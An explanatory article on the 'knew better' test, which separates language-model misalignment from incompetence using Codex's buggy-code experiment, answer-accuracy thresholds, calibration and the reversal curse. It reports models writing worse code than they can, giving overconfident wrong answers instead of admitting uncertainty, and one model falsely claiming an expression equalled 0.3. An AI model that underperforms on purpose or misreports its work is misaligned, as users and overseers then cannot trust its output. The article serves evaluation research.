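# Partial and prompt-dependent knowledge in the "knew better" test of misalignment

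## The "knew better" test and its first statements

The "knew better" test is an informal name for a family of tests that sort a language model's failures into misalignment and incompetence. When the model gives a bad answer, an evaluator looks for evidence that it had the knowledge or skill to give a better one. If it did, the evaluator classes the failure as misalignment, meaning that the fault lies in what the model is trying to do. Otherwise, the failure counts as incompetence. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, gives an early and unusually exact version of the test.

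The difference matters because ignorance tends to shrink as models improve, while a fault in the aim may persist or even grow, since a better model is better at whatever it is doing. Chen and colleagues said they looked for such faults in Codex because they wanted to find problems that more capability would leave in place or make worse.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers first train it on a large amount of text to predict how each passage continues, a stage called pre-training. A user then supplies a text prompt, and a program samples the next token, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because sampling involves chance, the same model can answer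 the same prompt correctly one time and wrongly the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Near zero, the program nearly always picks the most likely token, while higher values raise the chance of drawing unlikely ones.

Giving a model more tries can greatly increase the share of problems it solves. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen and colleagues released with their paper, Codex solved 28.8% with one try per problem and 70.2% with 100 tries per problem, where a problem counted as solved if at least one try worked.

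Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning its GPT models, which had learned from general text, on public Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work.

### Motives, knowledge and ability

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition of "alignment". An AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Christiano's definition is about motives, and he deliberately left out knowledge and ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer in fact prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake, but it is still aligned. Learning more about the employer's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

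Other writers use "misaligned" more broadly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a system as misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. The primer's mundane example is a model that misses some context and tells a user to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic. On Christiano's definition, this would be an ordinary error of understanding, unless the model understood that the user needed to bring the car.

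Because of that "unless", an observer using the narrow definition can't classify a bad answer without finding out what the assistant knew. An assistant that buys apples out of ignorance comes home with the same bag as one that buys apples while knowing about the oranges.

Motives are even harder to examine directly in language models. Chen and colleagues start from the same informal definition, citing Christiano, but note that it is ambiguous how to apply it to these models, since it is unclear how far they have intentions or what those would be. Abilities are easier to measure, so the researchers looked for conditions they could test by experiment and wrote them almost entirely in terms of what the model can do. They still use "intent misalignment" for a failure that comes from what the model is trying to do. A failure that comes from lacking the knowledge or skill the task needs is a capability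 failure.

### The definition in the Codex paper

The main text of the paper has a loose version. A system is misaligned if there is some task that people want it to do and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it; a system that lacks the ability is "just incompetent". The quotation marks around the first two words are the authors' own. The exact version is in an appendix. A model that generates text or code is intent misaligned if, in some case, all of the following hold:

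1. The user would prefer that the model output A.
2. The model outputs B.
3. The model is capable of outputting A instead.
4. The model is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook, but it matters when a model can't tell what the user wants. For example, a user asks for "a letter to Sam" without saying that Sam is a judge, and a model that can write both formal and chatty letters writes a chatty one. The model meets the third condition because it could have written the formal letter, but it couldn't tell from the request which kind the user wanted. Under the fourth condition, it therefore doesn't count as misaligned, much as the assistant with the apples doesn't under Christiano's definition.

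The test depends on what "capable" means. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity, "possibly latent", to perform it. A latent capacity is one that the model does not show by default but that someone can bring out without teaching it anything new. They give two ways to establish that a model is capable of a task, and either is enough. The first is to get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used, editing the network itself ("model surgery"), or using any other technique that draws on abilities already there. These techniques are called elicitation. The second is to show that the model can do another task that requires the first.

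An arithmetic example of the indirect way comes from the discussion under a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing about AI alignment. The post was a call for research by Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the Codex paper. Adding three-digit numbers requires adding single digits. If a model gets better at three-digit sums in a way that implicitly shows better knowledge of single-digit sums, but does no better when asked for single-digit sums directly, then on this reasoning it would be misaligned on the single-digit sums.

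The definition counts latent capacity because it could never apply to anything if a model's abilities were judged only by its ordinary behaviour. A model that outputs B by default would then count as unable to output A, and every failure would be a capability failure. The definition therefore needs evidence of ability that is independent of the answer under examination, and elicitation supplies it. With language models, ordinary behaviour can also understate ability because pre-training rewards plausible continuations of text. A model's ordinary output therefore reflects the continuation it predicts is likely, which can be much worse than the best it could write.

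These are sufficient conditions, so one successful elicitation can establish that a model was capable, but a failed attempt is only some evidence of inability, not proof, because a better prompt might have worked. It is also unclear how much an evaluator can help the model before the help starts to teach it. In the same Alignment Forum discussion, a participant defending the approach conceded that there was no precise criterion for when fine-tuning is minimal enough to reveal knowledge without adding any.

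A commenter there objected more sharply to the indirect route, pointing out that someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can never know that the second task requires the first. The second task may require only a larger calculation that implies the answer to the first, and the model may be unable to extract that answer. The reply conceded that the route needs some assumption about what goes on inside the model, but argued that this was close enough for the purpose, since a model that knows X bundled with something else might well realise X after a little thought. The reply also raised the possibility that knowledge might be connected to the part of a model that makes plans but not to the part that produces answers, much as people can act on things they know subconsciously but cannot report. Prompting would then never bring out the knowledge, even though the model was using it.

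### The experiment with buggy code

Chen and colleagues applied their definition to Codex, which was trained on code from GitHub. Careless code there tends to appear near more careless code. A model that had learned to continue text in the same style should therefore write worse programs when the user's existing program contains mistakes, even though the user presumably doesn't want more of them.

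The researchers used 158 of the HumanEval problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a written description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest, which automatic tests then check. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote an extra solution with a subtle bug. They ran every problem with three other problems, drawn at random from those 30, placed before it in the prompt as worked examples. These examples had correct solutions in one condition and buggy solutions in another. A further condition had no examples. In some prompts, the researchers also inserted a comment just before the task, telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. The temperature was 0.2, low enough that the model mostly produced its likelier answers.

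One of the planted bugs shows what "subtle" means, since a hurried reader could easily miss it. The function takes the names of two planets and should return the planets whose orbits lie between them. The buggy version looks up both planets in a list and returns the part of the list from the first to the second. This works for Jupiter and then Neptune, but fails when the planet farther from the sun comes first. Given Earth and then Mercury, it returns nothing, although the description directly above the code lists Venus as the correct answer.

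Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap widened with model size. The added instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it did after good examples, so the shortfall did not depend on the user making a mistake first. Chen and colleagues concluded that they had found misalignment in Codex.

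The first two of the four conditions are easy to grant, because users want working code and Codex often supplied broken code. The evidence for the third, that Codex was capable of writing better code, is less direct. The researchers inferred this capability from the rate of bugs across 158 problems, which was lower after good examples. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model solves 40 problems in 100 after good examples and 30 after buggy ones. It can evidently do better than 30, but nobody can identify the ten solutions it held back. There may be no such ten, since its chance of success may have fallen slightly on every problem. The experiment therefore supports a claim about Codex in general, but an evaluator can't conclude from one broken function that the model knew how to write it properly.

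They did not test the fourth condition. They assumed that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction to write correct code, which by their definition of "capable" would make it capable of telling when the user wanted correct code. This is plausible, because recognising a fixed sentence is among the easiest tasks for a network of this kind. But the assumption covers only the prompts that contained the instruction. In the others, Codex would have had to infer that a user whose code has bugs still wants correct code.

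*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* names one rival explanation as probably the most important. The buggy examples may have been so unlike Codex's training data that it could not write good code after them. The result would then be a failure of robustness, which is a kind of incompetence. The paper considers this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub holds plenty of poor code and the bugs were designed to be common ones, such as loops that stop one step early and single-character slips, in programs that run without complaint but return the wrong answer. This is a good argument, but it is indirect because it relies on what the training data contained. A direct check would have been to fine-tune Codex briefly on correct solutions that follow buggy ones and see whether the gap closed.

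The gap between the models' performance after good examples and after bad ones grew with model size. This is some further evidence that strange input wasn't merely confusing the models, since one might expect larger and more capable ones to cope with it better. Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in his *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021, suggested that larger models are better at picking up the correlation between earlier bugs and later ones. But part of the growth may occur because a small model that solves almost nothing after good examples can't do much worse after bad ones.

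### When the model shows elsewhere that it knows

Code has the advantage that a computer can check it. In her call for research, Barnes wanted other people to carry the approach over to ordinary language, and for that purpose she offered a second, rougher definition. A model is "obviously misaligned" with respect to a task if it does things it shouldn't that it has enough knowledge to avoid. Her examples were:

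- plainly toxic output;
- a wrong answer in place of an admission of uncertainty, where the model should know that it is uncertain;
- a wrong answer to a question when someone can show that the model "knows" the answer in another context;
- work of lower quality than the model is capable of.

A model also counts as having known better if an evaluator can get significantly better results by changing the prompt without adding information about the task. Barnes judged whether a change added information by asking whether it would help a person do better. If it would not, any improvement must come from knowledge the model already had. Her example was a model that does better when the evaluator presents a question as text to complete. The same applies to improvements from adjusting the temperature.

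The third example on that list is the simplest form of the "knew better" test, with no fine-tuning and no comparison of rates. An evaluator asks a question, gets a wrong answer, finds another context in which the same model gives the right one, and therefore classes the first answer as misalignment. If a person blurts out the wrong capital of Australia and names the right one a minute later, it is natural to say she knew it. The evidence can be weaker for a model that samples its answers, because the right answer may have appeared only once in fifty tries, or only after a very particular wording. Barnes put "knows" in quotation marks and did not say how often, or in how many contexts, the right answer has to appear.

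She acknowledged that it is generally hard to find out what a model knows. As a stopgap, she listed what she and her colleagues were fairly sure the largest models of 2021 could and could not do. The models could probably keep to a given style, spell and punctuate English almost perfectly, judge the sentiment of a passage, say "I don't know", and tell common misconceptions from correct answers to fairly well-known questions. They probably could not do mental arithmetic with more than a few digits, keep track of many conditions at once, or recall facts that appear only a few times on the internet.

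In a more detailed sketch of the same project, she shortened the lists for hired labellers to use. The new list includes "getting facts correct", without qualification, among the things that models were not capable of. She presented the list as a first attempt, to be refined later by experts or by testing each model. Taken literally, however, the entry on facts cancels the clause about other contexts. A labeller who assumes that models can't get facts right will attribute every factual error to incompetence, even on a question that the model answered correctly five minutes earlier. Such a list classifies whole types of task as possible or impossible, but a model's knowledge of facts varies from one question to the next.

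Barnes also proposed adapting the Codex experiment directly to factual questions. One version of a trivia quiz prompt would include common misconceptions, and another would include the correct answers to the same questions. The experiment would then compare how well the model answers the rest of the quiz under each prompt. If the model does worse after the misconceptions, its results with the other prompt show that it could have done better. This inference would have the same limits as the Codex one, since it also infers capability from a difference in rates.

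The difficulty remains with models newer than those of 2021. A reader of Redwood Research's blog, discussing poor behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, asked how much of it was misalignment and how much a lack of capability, and how anyone could tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it accurately. The reader added that recognising one's own lack of a capability is itself a capability, which current models mostly lack. This complicates the second example on Barnes's list, because a model can only be at fault for hiding its uncertainty if it could detect that uncertainty.

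### What A and B stand for

A commenter on Barnes's post questioned what kind of thing A and B are in the formal definition. If they are particular outputs, such as two specific chunks of code, then the third condition requires the model to be able to produce exactly chunk A, and the fourth requires it to be able to recognise situations in which the user wants exactly that chunk. Very few real cases would qualify, and those that did would not be very informative.

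A and B could instead be properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code". This is the natural reading, but users may also care that the code is short, clear or elegant. A user prefers working code to buggy code when everything else is equal, which is seldom the case. So a model that falls short on one property might be striking a balance that the user would accept, and an evaluator who looks at that property alone can't tell. The commenter thought that the Codex experiment would probably hold up under this stricter standard but that the definition in general did not.

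The reply accepted most of this. It said that A and B were meant as properties, with "all else being equal" implied, and that this qualification had seemed unlikely to change many conclusions. Ideally, A would be the best answer according to the user and B would be every worse answer, but narrower categories are simpler to analyse. The reply also argued against judging a model on single cases. Even a classifier that guesses at random will sometimes sort the user's wishes correctly, so an evaluator who picks favourable examples could make any model appear to understand what the user wants.

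The objection is much weaker for short factual questions. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "the correct answer" and "Canberra" are nearly the same thing, so being concise hardly conflicts with being right. The fourth condition is also usually easy to meet, because people who ask such questions almost always want the truth. A novelist who needs a character to get the answer wrong is an exception, but would normally say so. The third condition, whether the model was capable of the right answer, remains in dispute.

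### Whether a text predictor can be misaligned

Another objection concerns the word "misaligned" itself. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah praised the Codex experiment because it captured his expectation that dangerous AI systems will "know" how to do what people want but will not be "motivated" to do it. A commenter replied that this credits the model with too much. The commenter argued that GPT-3, the family that Codex came from, works more like a simulator of whatever process might have produced the text so far. On this view, the model has no wish to be helpful or unhelpful. It continues the text in a probable way, and buggy code is likely to be followed by more buggy code. That would be the intended behaviour, and skilled users have learned to write their prompts accordingly.

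Shah answered that "know" and "capable" do not imply goals. One can say that Google Maps knows about traffic patterns without supposing that it wants anything. He said that the model is not "motivated" to help, which does not imply that it is motivated to do something else. He also did not accept that a model's training objective excuses it; he cared about whether the model solved his problem. AI researchers have collected many cases in which a system maximised the reward its designers had written down but defeated their purpose, and they call these misalignment even though the system did what its training had rewarded.

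The commenter then suggested that the word felt wrong because the Codex result was predictable. Anyone told that the model predicts likely continuations would expect bugs to follow bugs. Shah replied that obviousness was irrelevant, since a system can be obviously misaligned. The commenter eventually accepted the word.

The two sides largely agreed on how Codex works. Chen and colleagues had themselves written that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful. They predicted from this that confused code will lead to confused code, and insecure code to insecure code, regardless of whether the model could do better. An evaluator can check that prediction and the two capability conditions without settling whether there is any intention behind the output.

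The objection does affect how much to read into a positive result. The commenter argued that a model with no motives of its own has no motive to do harm, and that a user can redirect it just by changing the prompt. If such a model is found to be misaligned, that means it had the ability and that the process driving its output was aimed at something other than the user's purpose. It does not imply resistance or concealment. Whether this stays true as models change depends on their training. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described large language models as natively "dynamical systems, not optimizers", which developers have to train both to pursue goals and to share human ones. It said it was unclear which of these two properties will hold up better as models grow.

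## Knowing as a probability of answering correctly

Under Barnes's clause about other contexts, a model that is right once in fifty tries counts the same as one that is right forty-nine times. The obvious fix is to treat knowing as a matter of degree and measure how often the model is right.

Accuracy on a question, the share of sampled answers that are correct, is easy to confuse with confidence and calibration. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to an answer being correct, which an evaluator can read from the network's output or ask the model to state in words. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many questions. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are correct.

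Suppose a model names the wrong inventor of a machine in seven samples out of ten. It might assign its answers a 30% probability of being correct, so that a user who sees the figure would know to doubt them, or it might assign them 95%. Its accuracy is the same either way. A model can also be well calibrated without knowing many facts. For example, a model that guessed at coin tosses and reported 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated.

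### The question grade and the majority threshold

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned accuracy on a single question into a score. They sampled eight answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and had another language model compare each answer with the correct one. The question grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers to question q and i is the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are only partly right drop out of the fraction, and so do replies that don't attempt the question. Three correct answers, one incorrect, two partly right and two non-answers give a grade of 3/4. A model that declined to answer six times and was right the other two would get a perfect grade, so g(q) measures how accurate the model is when it commits itself. In practice, such replies made up less than 5% of the total.

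The evaluator then picks a threshold, τ, and counts the model as passing the question if g(q) is greater than τ. Calderon and colleagues set τ at 0.5, which they call a "natural majority threshold". With eight gradable answers, the model needs at least five correct. (There may be several questions about the same fact, and whether the model has to pass one or all of them is a separate choice.)

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, made the same division for a task that depends on reasoning instead of memory. They used Countdown puzzles, which involve reaching a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. They sampled several responses to each puzzle and labelled it solvable if more than half were correct, and unsolvable otherwise. The labels depend on the model as well as the puzzle, since a puzzle that has a solution is still labelled unsolvable if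 the model finds it only four times in ten.

There are a few good reasons for choosing 0.5. Above it, a single answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The correct answer must also be the most common one, so anyone who samples many answers and takes the most frequent will probably get it. A correct answer can still be the most common below 0.5, for example at 30%, if the wrong answers are scattered widely enough. 0.5 is also the break-even point under a simple scoring rule that Guan and colleagues used to train models, which gives one point for a correct answer, none for declining and minus one for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p earns an average of 2p − 1 points by answering, which is better than declining only if p is above 0.5. A heavier penalty for errors would raise the break-even point.

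The 0.5 threshold is a practical choice, not a finding about what knowing is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) also split questions at 0.5, but sometimes used 0.25 for a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved few of those problems more than half the time, so a threshold of 0.5 would have left too few above it. That is a sensible reason to change the threshold in an experiment, but it would be a strange reason for deciding what the model knew.

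The required success rate can greatly change how many problems a model passes, even when its average accuracy is fixed. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) compares a model that solves each problem half the time with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50% accuracy. If the evaluator requires a success rate of at least 0.1, the first model passes every problem and the second passes half. At 0.9, the first passes none and the second still passes half. At exactly 0.5, the first model's result depends on whether the rule is "at least" or "more than".

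The grade itself is also noisy. Calderon and colleagues found that eight samples per question were enough to estimate the overall share of facts above the threshold to within about half a percentage point. But that precision comes from averaging over some two thousand facts, and the verdict on any one question is much less reliable. A model with a true success rate of 60% on a question should pass, but it will get five or more right out of eight only about 59% of the time. The "knew better" test asks whether the model knew the answer to a particular question, so it requires many more samples per question than estimating a percentage for a whole benchmark.

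### Partial knowledge and luck

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of samples. An evaluator who draws eight samples and uses the majority threshold will conclude about 94% of the time that the model doesn't know the answer. But the probability that all eight answers are wrong is only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so an evaluator who requires just one correct answer will conclude about 94% of the time that the model does know it.

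The second evaluator is using a version of pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k tries. If an evaluator has already drawn n samples, of which c are correct, the estimate for one question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible batches of k samples that contain no correct answer. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) describes pass@k as a measure of a model's potential performance. The results for Codex with one try and with 100 tries were measures of this kind. They made sense for code because nobody writes a working function by accident, so one success in 100 tries is good evidence of some ability.

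A short factual answer can be right by accident. If a model knows nothing about a multiple-choice question with four options and picks at random each time, the chance that it misses eight times in a row is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so it answers correctly at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time. For the model with 30% accuracy, the figure was 94%. A past correct answer is therefore almost no evidence of knowledge on a question like this.

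The majority threshold is much better at excluding blind guessers, which get five or more right out of eight only about 3% of the time. But it also fails nearly every model with a 30% success rate, including models that do know something. An alternative is to compare the model's success rate with the rate it would achieve by guessing. The same success rate can then be good evidence of partial knowledge on one question and almost none on another. For an open question, such as who founded an obscure religious movement, blind guessing hardly ever works, so three correct answers in ten are strong evidence that the model has picked up something about the fact. For a question with four options, 30% is barely above the 25% expected from chance, and it would take nearly 500 samples to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence.

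People who check benchmarks have begun to screen for this problem. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric that rates a task's vulnerability to guessing from 0 to 3. A task gets at least a 2 if uninformed guessing would succeed 10% of the time or more, or if surface hints in the question would let a semi-informed guesser reach that rate. A four-option question meets the first condition, since random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

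But a model can pass even a majority threshold by guessing. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite number can be divided by a whole number other than 1 and itself, and about three-quarters of the numbers in that range qualify. A model that named numbers at random would therefore get a question grade of about 0.75, even if it didn't know what "composite" meant.

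Guesses can also be consistent. If someone asks for the nationality of a little-known footballer with an Italian surname, a model that has never come across him may answer "Italian" every time. Its question grade will be 1 if he is Italian and 0 if he is Argentinian, and drawing more samples will not reveal that it was guessing. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that were hard to guess, and in multiple-choice questions they shuffled the options so that each position held the correct answer exactly twice in eight tries. A model that always picked the second option would therefore get a grade of 0.25, the same as a random guesser gets on average. Shuffling would not detect a model that picked "Italian" wherever it appeared.

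### Four grades from 2024

An earlier scheme avoided choosing a single threshold. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) needed to know which facts a model already had before they trained it on new ones. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions, so they put four worked examples before each question to show it the format.

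The choice of examples affected the answers, so they repeated each question with ten random sets of examples. For each set, they took one "greedy" answer, made by always choosing the most likely token, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four grades. The last column below shows the model's accuracy on separate test questions of each grade after brief fine-tuning on a natural mixture of questions.

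| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Any | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Any | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | 1.8% |

The accuracies suggest that the grades reflect what the model knew before fine-tuning. The test facts did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned, and its accuracy fell steeply from each grade to the next. Using ten sets of examples also made the "unknown" grade more reliable. With fewer sets, the fine-tuned model could answer more of the questions that the researchers had classed as unknown.

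Only the weakest of the "known" grades is doubtful. Gekhman and colleagues assumed that if a model sometimes gives the correct answer, it must have some association with the fact. One of their weakly known examples is the question of what kind of work Scott McGrew does. The model's answers included film director, actor and musician, as well as the correct answer, journalist. This looks a lot like guessing from a limited set of common occupations. If each of 160 samples had an independent 2% chance of being correct by luck, at least one would be correct about 96% of the time.

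After fine-tuning, the model scored 14.1% on weakly known facts and 1.8% on unknown ones. This could be because it half-knew the weakly known facts, or because questions that are easy to guess before fine-tuning are also easy to guess afterwards. The researchers pointed out that there is no independent record of what a model knows to check a scheme like this against.

### Confidence and self-knowledge

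Accuracy alone can't show whether a model could have detected its own uncertainty, which matters for Barnes's example of the model that should have admitted it was uncertain. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did the best-known early study of this, using models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The researchers first tested multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The probabilities the largest model gave to the letters matched its accuracy well across many subjects, and calibration generally improved with model size. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply, because the models tended to avoid that option. Good calibration on listed options might only mean that a model can compare them, which is easier than judging whether any of them is right.

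To test that harder judgement, they had the model answer an open question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general. On short-answer tasks, the model judged its answers even better when the prompt also included five of its samples for comparison. For example, a model that had produced both James Monroe and Thomas Jefferson as the third US president could more easily reject Monroe when it saw both names.

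The researchers also trained models to predict, before giving any answer, whether they would get a question right. They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and separated the questions the model could answer from the others fairly well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a story-completion task, the score was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.85 after training on that kind of task. Some of this success may not have been self-knowledge, because a model could do well by learning which questions are hard for everybody. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

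Nearly all of these results come from models that had only been pre-trained. In a quick experiment with a model further trained on human preferences, the probabilities looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them, because they still contained the right information on the wrong scale. Kadavath and colleagues noted that heavier training of this kind might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature setting could fix.

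The more recent *Knowing When to Quit* examines what models do with whatever self-knowledge they have. Guan and colleagues gave Countdown puzzles of increasing difficulty to five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Without special instructions, the models almost never declined to answer, even at difficulty levels where they were usually wrong. One model, asked to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, tried several approaches, then wrote an expression equal to 0.6 and claimed it equaled 0.3.

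They looked more closely at Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, comparing whether it could solve each puzzle (by the majority threshold) with whether it tried. It answered a puzzle it couldn't solve in 20% of cases, and declined one it could solve in only 3.4%. Among the hardest puzzles, it declined only about 30% of those it should have.

This doesn't overturn the 2022 findings. A model may assign accurate probabilities to its answers and still never decline to answer if its training rewarded only correct answers and treated declining the same as a wrong answer. Some of the new results suggest this. When the prompt encouraged the models to admit defeat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model did so more often, which is evidence of a latent capacity in the sense of the Codex paper. But gpt-oss-120b still never declined, and the prompt's failure doesn't settle whether its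 overconfident answers are misalignment or incompetence.

### A model that is usually right

When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Canberra" in 90% of samples and "Sydney" in the rest. A user who asks once might get "Sydney". The model counts as knowing the answer under any threshold below 0.9, and it is clear what the user wanted. Under a simple reading of the "knew better" test, the wrong answer is therefore misalignment.

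But the run that produced Sydney used the same network and prompt as the runs that produced Canberra, and differed only in the random draw. If the model's aim was at fault in the Sydney run, it was equally at fault in the nine correct runs. Someone could reasonably say that it was, because a model that knows the answer shouldn't give Sydney a 10% chance. However, that criticism is of the model's whole distribution of answers, and it applies equally when a user gets Canberra. For a one-word answer, the operator could remove nearly all of these errors by lowering the temperature, without changing the network.

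Longer answers complicate this measure because the probabilities change as the model writes. A model may happen to begin with a remark about Australia's largest city, and Sydney may then become the most likely continuation, even though the right answer was more likely when the user asked. Whether the model "knew better" then depends on when the evaluator measures the probabilities.

These cases will be common. A model with 90% accuracy on each of 1,000 questions will get about 100 wrong in a single pass, and the evaluator can show that it usually answers each of those questions correctly. If each mistake counts as misalignment, the evaluator will report about 100 instances that may be only sampling noise.

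People make the same allowance for one another. When a basketball player who makes 90% of her free throws misses one, nobody suspects her of doing it on purpose, but they might if she missed only in games her brother had bet on. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia 100 times and gets it wrong ten times. If the errors are scattered at random, they are little evidence about its aim. They are stronger evidence if they were its answers to the only ten users who had mentioned that they thought the capital was Sydney. The overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, so the evaluator has to look at when the failures happen as well as how often.

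### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is scatter. They borrowed a standard result from statistics and applied it to one fixed model that answers the same question many times:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers then defined error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

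error-incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

The measure is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its mistakes are inconsistent. In the paper's interpretation, failures dominated by bias look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while failures dominated by variance look like industrial accidents.

For code, Hägele and colleagues scored each automatic test as 1 if the program passed and 0 if it failed. Suppose a model passes a given test with probability p. Its average score is p and the target is 1, so bias² is (1 − p)², variance is p(1 − p), and the error, their sum, is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so for a single pass-or-fail item it equals the success rate, p. If the Canberra question is scored as right or wrong, it has an error of 0.10, of which 0.09 is variance and 0.01 is bias². A question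 the model gets right 30% of the time has an error of 0.70, of which 0.21 is variance and 0.49 is bias².

The decomposition adds more information when there are several ways of being wrong. Suppose a model gets a four-option question right 30% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer every other time, its error-incoherence is again 0.30, using a version of the measure based on squared differences. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, its error-incoherence rises to 0.53. The question grade is 0.3 in both cases, but a model that keeps giving one wrong answer has something like a mistaken belief, whereas one that varies its wrong answers seems not to have settled on anything.

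The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the amount of thinking (the text a model generates before its final answer) and with the number of actions the model took. Longer responses were also much more incoherent than shorter responses to the same question, although about equally accurate, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise only because harder questions tend to need more thinking.

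Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent or more so, although this last trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, as theory predicts, but did not change bias.

The "knew better" test and *The Hot Mess of AI* can classify the same failure in opposite ways. When a model usually gets an item right, the test classes an occasional failure as misalignment, because the usual success is the best evidence that the model knew better. *The Hot Mess of AI* attributes most of the error on that item to variance, which it treats as the opposite of misalignment. When a model always gives the same wrong answer, all the error is bias, which the paper puts on the side of misalignment. But nothing in the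 sampled answers shows that the model had the knowledge, so the test classes the failure as incompetence unless some form of elicitation brings the knowledge out.

Neither verdict is reliable on its own. Bias can come from ignorance, as when a model that has never read about the Argentinian footballer calls him Italian every time. Hägele and colleagues say that bias would also include any gap between what the developers rewarded in training and what they wanted, but believe their own tasks had no significant gap of that kind. Their results therefore don't show how models fail when the training goal was wrong, the case that worries many alignment researchers most.

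Bias and variance describe how a model's answers are distributed, so a single wrong answer has neither. An evaluator can rerun the same prompt many times to see whether the error was typical. If most reruns are correct, the model had the knowledge and the failure was probably due to random sampling. If nearly all are wrong, the error is systematic, but it could still come from ignorance. Barnes's comparison between prompts gives stronger evidence of misalignment, provided the model fails consistently with one prompt and succeeds reliably with the other.

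## Facts a model can state in one form and not in another

A model can fail consistently with one prompt and succeed reliably with another because it can state a fact in only one direction. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this problem, in which a model that has learned "A is B" from its training data often can't infer "B is A".

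GPT-4's failure counts as misalignment under Barnes's clause about other contexts, because GPT-4 stated the same fact correctly when the question was about Cruise. A person who answered the first question but could not answer the second would seem to be joking or hiding something. Whether the same inference holds for a language model depends on how training stores facts.

### Invented people and real ones

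Berglund and colleagues wanted facts that no model could have seen in training, so they had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, which they paired at random to make sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 of the invented people and after it for another 30. A further 30 appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on these sentences and tested them with new wordings at a temperature of zero.

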